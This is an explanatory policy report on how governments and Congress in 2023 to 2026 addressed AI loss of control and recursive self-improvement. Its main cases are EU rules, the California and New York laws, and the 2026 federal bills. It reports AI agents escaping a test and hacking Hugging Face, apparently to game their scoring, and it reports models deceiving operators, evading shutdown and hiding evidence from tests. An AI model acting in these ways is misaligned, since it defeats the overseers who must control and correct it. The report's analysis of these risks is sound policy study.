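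The report's main idea for policymakers is what it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a danger is real. Precautions cost 1 unit, and the harm would cost 100. A government that acts now pays 1 whatever happens. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger is not real. If the danger is real, it pays 1 when proof arrives in time to act, and 100 when it doesn't. If *q* is the chance that proof of a real danger arrives in time, the average cost of waiting is

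0.05 × [*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 100].

With *q* = 0.9, waiting has an expected loss of about 0.55, so it is better than acting. With *q* = 0.5, its expected loss is about 2.5, so acting is better. Waiting and acting are equally good when *q* is about 0.81.

This assumes that precautions work. If early measures would fail half the time because nobody yet understood the problem, acting now would lead to an average loss of 3.5, made up of 1 for the precautions and 2.5 for the harm that still occurs. Waiting would then be better even with *q* = 0.5, as long as later measures worked.

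Both arguments about AI make *q* smaller. If systems behave well only under test, proof of danger may not appear until they are in use, and if people can't regain control, proof that arrives with the accident is useless. Recursive self-improvement would shorten the time between a warning and the danger. Sceptics can reply that smaller accidents would reveal the danger first. The hacking incidents of 2026 partly support this reply, since they were real failures from which people recovered.

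Governments could also try to increase *q* by agreeing in advance which signs to watch for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to detect threats. It lists seven kinds of warning behaviour, such as deceiving operators, acquiring resources without permission and avoiding shutdown, and sets out a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 nobody has observed any of these behaviours, and at level 1 they appear only in research. At level 4 there are widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

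The scale would help most if governments decided beforehand what to do at each level. But it does not show how long they would have between levels, and by level 5 people have already lost control. More basically, the experts who helped with the project thought policymakers often did not know what "loss of control" meant.

### Europe's code

The clearest official wording on both arguments is in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It repeats the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control and mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The preamble creates no duties, but the Act itself requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

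The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet that requirement. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and mitigate. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes it lists include self-improvement and a model creating or improving other AI models on its own.

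Unlike the summit declarations, the code gives developers a duty to consider recursive self-improvement, but only as a route to losing control. It does not address the separate worry that AI research might become too fast for institutions to follow, even if every system behaved as its makers intended.

The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers themselves, however, propose the level of risk they consider acceptable.

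### California and New York

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, quoted in an analysis published by the California Legislature, pointed to growing evidence of severe harm from hacking, biological attacks "and loss of control". Legislators put the same three dangers, and the words "loss of control", into SB 53, a less strict bill that became law in September 2025.

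*California SB 53* (2025), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct, including "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

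Legislators didn't define loss of control, so a court would have to decide what it means. They clearly didn't require the loss to be permanent. A model that escaped for an afternoon and injured one person would probably qualify. This makes the law easier to apply, but it covers much smaller events than the one described in the loss-of-control argument.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

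- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- explain in the plan how they manage risks from using their models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets round oversight;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those internal risks.

All developers of such models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

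These definitions leave a gap. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test and hacks another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If nobody is injured and the damage stays below $1 billion, the developer must report the incident only if the model deceived the developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. The developer would not have to report such an escape if the model acted openly, even though the incident is the kind of early warning that could resolve the evidence dilemma.

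In 2025, New York legislators first passed a stronger version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have barred large companies from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of its text with California's. Under the eventual compromise, New York adopted much of California's wording but kept several of its own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

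The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not ban deploying dangerous models. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's, so they also cover a model evading its developer's control. New York's legislators also copied California's finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but left out the examples that followed. As a result, the phrase "loss of control" appears only in the definition of a reportable incident.

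New York is stricter than California in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A Californian company can choose its own reasonable schedule for the summaries on internal use, but in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to the schedule. Large developers must also pay for that office. The New York statute takes effect on 1 January 2027.

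| Text | Names loss of control | Defines it | Threshold | Duty on developers | Penalty | Names RSI or automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes, as "issues of control" | No | None | None | None | No |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Yes, as evading oversight | By examples | Planned | None | None | No, only "adaptation" |
| Paris, 2025 | No | No | None | None | None | No |
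| New Delhi, 2026 | No | No | None | None | None | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Yes | Developers propose one | Assess and reduce the risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, as a cause of loss of control |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | Any injury for an incident; over 50 casualties or $1 billion for a catastrophe | Plan, publish, report | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE | Yes | No | Same as California | Plan, publish, report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |

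### A defence committee and the United Nations

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The law is binding, but only on defence officials, who must study the subject and report on it. Because AGI is a level of ability, a committee can plan for it, or for a rival reaching it first, without accepting that AI could escape control or improve itself.

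In 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus. The resolution, whose title begins with "Seizing the opportunities", is mainly about sustainable development. The Assembly has since created an independent scientific panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues say their report complements the panel's work, because the panel also considers broader matters such as human rights, fairness and privacy.

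The Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023 and held another session on it in September 2026. A session is evidence that the subject has reached the most senior diplomats, and speakers can use it to state a position in public, but it doesn't commit their governments to anything. To impose obligations on every member state, the Council must pass a resolution, which any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto.

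### Why loss of control appears more often

Five of the seven texts in the table name some form of loss of control, while only the European one names recursive self-improvement.

The White House committee of 2016 described Good's loop of self-improvement and the fear of losing control together, then set both aside. Loss of control came first only among texts in which governments treat the danger as something to address. Britain's national strategy took non-aligned AGI seriously in 2021, and the Bletchley signatories named issues of control in 2023. Models that train other models appeared in the preamble to the European law in 2024.

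The count of five also makes the arguments look more widely adopted than they were, because officials copied from one another. The European preamble reuses the Bletchley phrase. California took its three dangers from an expert report, and New York took its definitions from California. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical plans and transparency reports. The two state laws are therefore weaker evidence of wide adoption than they would be if each state had reached its conclusions separately.

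The vagueness of "loss of control" has probably helped the phrase spread. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition in the AI literature or in other industries. In car safety it can mean a vehicle swerving off the driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity it can mean a leak of personal data. Even the two definitions that came out of wide consultation differ. The 2025 safety report implied that there would be no clear way to regain control, while the European code doesn't require the loss to be permanent.

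Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is reserved for permanent outcomes such as human extinction. An official who worries only about a deviation can sign the same text as one who fears extinction. Stix and colleagues warn that people who hear every malfunction called a loss of control may stop listening.

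But people also use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Timing explains more, because officials drafted nearly all these texts before June 2026, when Anthropic published detailed figures on how much of its AI development Claude was doing. Until then, officials had only a theoretical argument about self-improvement, but they could already read reports of models deceiving people in tests.

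Loss of control is also easier to write into law than self-improvement because it is an event. A law can require a company to report it and penalise the company for failing to do so. Self-improvement is a process inside a laboratory, and it causes no injury when it begins. California, for example, requires a transparency report when a developer makes a new model available to outsiders, so a company that used a model only to build the next one could delay its report.

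The rules on internal use partly close this gap. A model that does AI research inside the company is in internal use, so the state should receive a summary of any assessment of its catastrophic risks. Legislators can therefore learn something about automated research even if they never accepted the argument about it. In California the default is a summary every three months, which may be too slow if research keeps speeding up.

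Governments may also have avoided the subject because they want faster AI research. In New Delhi they recognised that wider access to research infrastructure could promote AI's use in science, and took note of a voluntary network meant to speed its adoption. A process is harder to list as a danger when a finance ministry hopes for it. This explanation is plausible, but these texts offer no direct evidence for it. The next few years should help to distinguish it from the explanation based on timing. Laws drafted after 2026 should mention automated research much more often if officials were only waiting for evidence, but will probably continue to leave it out if governments want the speed.

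### How much it costs to name a risk

A sceptic can object that governments lose nothing by naming a risk. The summits and the negotiations in New York both support this view. At the summits, governments wrote about control in 2023 and oversight in 2024, then dropped both in 2025 without obvious consequences for themselves. In New York, the compromise that added California's clause about evading a developer's control also removed the ban on dangerous deployments and cut the largest penalty by nine-tenths.

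Even so, the voluntary promises made in Seoul later helped to produce a law. By 2025 publishing a safety plan had become normal for leading companies, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one that year. California's legislators cited this voluntary practice as a reason for their law, since not every developer was reporting enough. The law requires large developers to follow the plans they publish, which was previously voluntary.

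A company can still weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are also small. California's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that amount, and the largest developers earn many times more.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing violations. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York's office may do better, because it will have its own funding and can make rules.

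The record of enforcement is too short to settle the matter. European regulators gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. California's law has applied since the start of 2026, but the state keeps incident reports confidential and does not have to publish an anonymized summary until 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a lack of reports means that there were no incidents, the definitions are too narrow, or companies did not report what happened.

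## Washington from 2023 to 2026

By 2026 California and the European Union had passed laws imposing duties on AI developers, but the United States Congress had not. Its members listened to warnings in 2023, then backed away for a long period before drafting bans on self-improving AI in late 2026.

### Interest, then retreat

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI could "go quite wrong" and proposed a licensing agency for the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, read out an old statement in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal misread this warning about losing control of AI, suggesting that Altman might have had the effect on jobs in mind.

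In July Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee. Two months later Blumenthal and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, proposed a licensing scheme. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums, including one on doomsday scenarios, with executives, researchers and campaigners. The resulting "roadmap", in May 2024, recommended $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left legislation to the committees.

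The retreat had already begun by September 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, arguing that rules aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The bill would have required developers to build in a kill switch (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Eight California Democrats in the House had asked for the veto, including Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley and two years later proposed one of the strictest AI bills in Congress.

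President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Officials also began using the word "doomer". In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that the doomers' story was wrong. He argued that they had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals behind, but the best companies' models were still close in performance.

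Sacks was one of the few officials to answer the argument about recursive self-improvement (RSI) on its merits. His evidence counts against one company pulling far ahead of the rest, but it is consistent with several companies speeding up together, since they would also stay close to one another.

Some Republicans did not join the retreat. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). A year later it had not reached a vote.

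### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers store and share code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

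METR published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would be scored. Nobody had asked the agents to attack anyone, but people managed to stop them.

The administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that the review's terms were unclear and that observers doubted its force. Congress was in recess, and several relevant bills were already pending. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before the attack.

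### Three weeks in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. His warning combined the arguments about loss of control and self-improvement, because he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving systems. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

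Many of them spoke up the day after the resignation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, and Khanna wanted a new regulator like those for nuclear power and aircraft. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* also reports that Hawley told Altman a Senate subcommittee was investigating the July attack, and that Blumenthal sent Altman a separate letter. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff."

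Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, invited colleagues from both parties to a closed briefing the following week. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The invitation shows which experts Sanders trusted, but not what the audience came to believe.

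On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Within hours, Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed.

President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, said that an emergency attempt to regulate AI would make the United States lose the race to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, answered that the challenges of AI were "not a hoax", as quoted in Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*.

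Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The House had only four working days before the election, and it recessed without acting.

The strictest proposals came at the end of September. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. On 28 September Khanna announced his Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist. The next day Trump and the heads of six companies signed the administration's alternative, a voluntary accord, at the White House.

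On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, told Hawley's subcommittee that AI improving itself could lead to people losing control of it (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He said AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, and he gave about a 50 per cent chance that it will do the whole research process by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the AI to explain what it was doing. If some of those systems had unintended aims, their overseers might not notice in time. He expected such aims to become harder to detect, because models increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to hide evidence.

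He also made two requests that legislators could act on. He wanted much more transparency, and complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He also wanted the government to move computing power away from automating research. By his figures, Anthropic and OpenAI spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and he suggested 10 per cent as an example.

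That would cut the computing power used for research by four-fifths, but a percentage cap allows more research computing as a company grows. A company that doubled its total computing power every year would return to its original level of research computing in about two years and four months. A senator who wanted a lasting slowdown would need to cap the amount rather than the share.

### After the midterms

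Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is weak evidence of a mandate to act on loss of control, because the poll combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for reasons such as electricity bills. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that voters also passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. There was no comparable ballot measure on superintelligence.

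In a Politico poll, about two in three Americans said there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast.

In November 2026, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They want it to examine malfunctions quickly and inform Congress, which was slow to respond in July. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also describe a dispute over a proposed select committee on AI, which some incoming committee leaders oppose because it would take work from their own panels. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, used the prospect of automated AI research to argue for a joint committee of both chambers in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026).

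New bills followed. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft was out by early December. (Senator Mark Warner had used the same name for a different proposal in July.) The main federal proposals then stood as follows:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | What it would do |
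|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Introduced in 2025 | Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Introduced | Developers keep the ability to shut systems down; Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D); Obernolte (R) on the first version only | Revised | Safety plans, incident reports, audits; the revision adds disclosure and audits for RSI |
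| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Introduced in September | Bans superintelligence; pauses advanced AI until an agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D) | Announced | Bans self-improving models until an agency approves them; criminal penalties |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Introduced | Developers need a licence to release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on the speed of progress |

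Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. The table leaves it out because its text was not yet public when Congress left to campaign.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the SAFE draft the strongest of the recent bills and the first to address self-improvement directly. Sanders and Casar's September bill could also be called the first, since it defines superintelligence partly by the ability to accelerate AI research. The SAFE draft is more specific about a regulator's powers. It would let a testing centre in the Commerce Department limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, limit what goes into developing them, and require set levels of human oversight.

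A limit on gains in ability would be hard to enforce. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic varied widely depending on how it was calculated, so a company and its regulator could easily disagree about whether the company had exceeded the limit. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap on it would miss progress that comes from better methods.

The Sanders–Casar, Khanna, revised FRONTIER and SAFE bills all address self-improvement, and their sponsors took it up within months of Anthropic publishing its figures in June. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would also make developers report "unsafe recursive self-improvement". This early evidence suggests that older official texts rarely name self-improvement because they predate such figures. If governments had left it out because they wanted faster research, new evidence should have changed little. However, introducing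 a bill commits its sponsor to little, and Congress has yet to pass any of these.

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", and reports Casar's reply that blog posts are "nice" but laws are "better".

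On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate. Only the president can declare one, as Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, and Sanders plans to try again in January with a Senate majority behind him. He said, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts" (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*), and then quoted Hinton and Bengio. The White House committee of 2016 had also deferred to experts when it concluded that general AI was decades away.

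The administration continued with its accord. According to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump had put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the force was to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. On 3 December the force met the AI companies, which agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January.

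CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying these controls should ensure "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access occurred in July. An administration whose president had called the alarm a hoax thus put a version of the loss-of-control concern into an official text, which is the fourth degree of uptake. It does not reach the fifth, because no law requires the companies to keep their promises.

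The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Trump has ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to improve the technology's poor public image. The name of the force is therefore not evidence of belief in superintelligence, and many federal documents that use the phrase will have nothing to do with systems beyond human ability.

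### Four positions

Supporters of a ban or pause argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that a mistake could be irreversible. Sanders accepts that the fears may prove wrong, but says he would "rather be safe than sorry". Phil Aroneanu, whose new campaign group models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, says a pause would also give a slow legislature time to write good law. The obvious drawbacks are the lost benefits of AI and the risk that other countries carry on developing it.

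What a ban covers also depends on how it defines superintelligence. The criteria in the Sanders–Casar bill include accelerating AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to operate when a person tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one of these were enough, some models might already qualify, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If a system had to meet all of them, a company could argue that its model fell just outside the ban. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Khanna's bill avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on what a system does, such as changing its own shutdown controls.

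Most of the other bills rely on testing, reporting and the power to intervene. This approach has attracted members of both parties, perhaps because similar rules for aircraft and medicines are familiar. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, defends his kill switch by saying that if people cannot turn off a rogue system, "we might as well just pack up our bags" and wait for the apocalypse on an island.

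Testing works less well if models behave differently when they recognise a test, as Kokotajlo told the Senate. A kill switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, a point Norbert Wiener made in 1960. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to find that its agents were probably responsible. Reporting duties complement a kill switch because they make it more likely that someone finds out in time to use it.

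Johnson prefers to let companies police themselves. The best argument for this is that companies understand their systems better than Congress does and can act sooner. Anthropic, for example, says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and no bill could have passed in that time. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why Amodei asks for legislation. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, takes a middle view. He rejects Trump's word "hoax" and wants industry to write rules first, some of which Congress could then make law.

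Opponents of emergency action make a further argument, about China, which deserves separate treatment because people in every camp have to answer it.

Neither party has a single position. Among Republicans, Luna wanted a special session, which Johnson opposed. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-sponsors the kill-switch bill but says "we need AI to flourish". Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at the same "Pro-Human AI Assembly" as Sanders. Yet several senators said their colleagues had not discussed AI regulation in depth at the Republicans' policy lunch on 15 September.

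Democrats disagree about how far to go and, in some cases, about whether the danger is real. A senior committee Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility, and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The same legislator supported a select committee, partly so that somebody else would have to learn about AI. Because the legislator voiced these doubts anonymously, public statements may overstate agreement within the party.

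### The race with China

The argument that regulation would let China win the AI race has three premises: American rules would slow American companies, China would not slow down in response, and falling behind China would be worse than the danger the rules are meant to reduce. An official can agree that AI could escape control and could improve itself, yet still oppose a pause on these grounds.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the rule. A duty to report an accident takes almost no time from research, whereas a halt stops it. Amodei's waiting period lies in between. If a company produced two new generations a year and could do nothing useful during each wait of 60 to 90 days, it would lose four to six months a year. The actual loss would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working. Whether the company would lose its lead depends on how far ahead it is, which Johnson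 did not estimate.

Johnson said that Congress could not impose a moratorium because the country would "lose our edge to China", but also that if companies want to slow down, "they should". These statements are hard to reconcile, because a voluntary slowdown would reduce the country's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. He could reply that companies know how much delay they can tolerate and Congress does not, but that argument is about who should decide and has little to do with China.

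The administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. These approvals seem inconsistent with the argument that staying ahead is important enough to rule out safety legislation, since that argument would also seem to justify strict limits on chips. Johnson and Jeffries both now support adding such limits to the annual defence bill, so legislators who disagree about safety rules can agree on a measure that protects the lead and might allow the United States to slow down without losing it.

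The second premise is a prediction about another government, which some Democrats want to influence. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland called for urgent talks with Beijing on testing, and Khanna's bill would seek enforceable agreements as well as export controls. American and Chinese officials agreed to a dialogue on AI in late September, but it commits neither side to slowing down.

The deepest disagreement is about the third premise. Amodei shares Johnson's fear of an authoritarian state building the most powerful AI first, and he opposes a pause partly for that reason. But he also thinks AI companies must slow down enough to keep control. People who think loss of control is very unlikely have no reason to give up any of the US lead, but if it is likely, building an uncontrollable system before China does gains little. The China argument therefore depends on a judgement about the danger, though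 officials often use it in place of one.

### What moved Congress

Congress showed much more visible alarm after Coxon's resignation than it had almost eight weeks earlier, when the July attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into a company, became public. Solender and The Straits Times both attribute the alarm to him. LaCasse reports that people familiar with the Klobuchar negotiations told Semafor his resignation was the main motive for the bill.

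The August recess explains only part of the difference. Dozens of members reacted to Coxon before Congress returned on 14 September, so they could also have posted messages and written letters about Hugging Face in July and August. The recess does explain why nobody held a hearing in August, and members' staff may have responded faster in early September because the session was about to resume.

The approaching election gave members another reason to speak. By September they had spent weeks among voters who were angry about data centres and worried about AI, and the vote was eight weeks away. A warning that arrived in mid-July would have had less electoral value.

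Company statements probably prolonged the alarm but did not start it. Amodei's essay came four days after the resignation, when the first wave of proposals was already over. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging Congress to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Agreement from Coxon's former colleagues may have mattered more, because it made him harder to dismiss as one disgruntled employee.

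The July attack may also have made Coxon's warning believable. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 with similar fears, and Congress did not react this way. Hawley and Blumenthal sent their letters in the week Coxon resigned, but both senators asked about Hugging Face, and METR's report was only two weeks old. Hawley's letter contained 16 detailed questions, so his staff may well have started on it earlier. Most likely, the attack provided the evidence, and someone with inside knowledge then told legislators what it meant in a sentence they could repeat.

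That is an inference from one sequence of events. A weekly count of members' statements on AI from June to October would help test it, because a rise that began after METR's report would suggest that Coxon had less influence.

Coxon feared systems that nobody could control, but Hindustan Times described Klobuchar's bill as aimed at nuclear and biological threats "enabled by AI", which sounds more like misuse. According to aides, the bill built on one that she and Thune had advanced in the previous Congress. As with *WarGames*, alarm about an unfamiliar danger led officials to revive a remedy they already had. The bills that address self-improvement directly took longer, and most came from other members.

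### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Sceptics suspect the people who give these warnings of commercial or partisan motives. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and complicated rules can burden small competitors more than large ones. As for partisan motives, Cruz and Sacks shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that support liberal causes. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group promoting the president's AI agenda, called the demands for regulation "naked political activism".

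Coxon says the decision was his own, and he gave up equity in a company that was preparing to go public. Anthropic says its safety work is genuine. Some of the nonprofits have ties to Anthropic staff, but people who fear the same danger would tend to work together anyway, so those ties don't show whether there was a campaign or only a shared conviction.

People also have financial reasons to play the danger down. Companies and their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections, and some that welcome oversight in public have warned against burdensome rules in private. A staff member in Jeffries's office built an AI tool, largely with Anthropic's Claude, that advised the Democratic leader to pursue hearings "rather than a bill". It also suggested he avoid echoing Coxon, because of the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office says he did not know about the tool and never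 used its material (Mesa, 2026, *Democrats' AI Dilemma*), so the episode is not evidence of his motives.

A company's specific proposals reveal more than its general warnings. In October Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) said the bill let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Anthropic was not alone in proposing such a limit, since the first version of the FRONTIER Act restricts emergency orders to much the same cases. But a company that expects catastrophe invites suspicion when it proposes narrow powers to prevent it. Amodei's November outline went further and would let the government block a model that failed independent tests.

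A waiting period on self-improvement would restrict whichever company had automated most of its research, and Anthropic may be that company. The proposal is therefore unlikely to be self-serving, unless the rule also stopped weaker rivals from catching up. Legislators could check whether a proposed limit would apply only to the most advanced models or to everyone who tries to build one.

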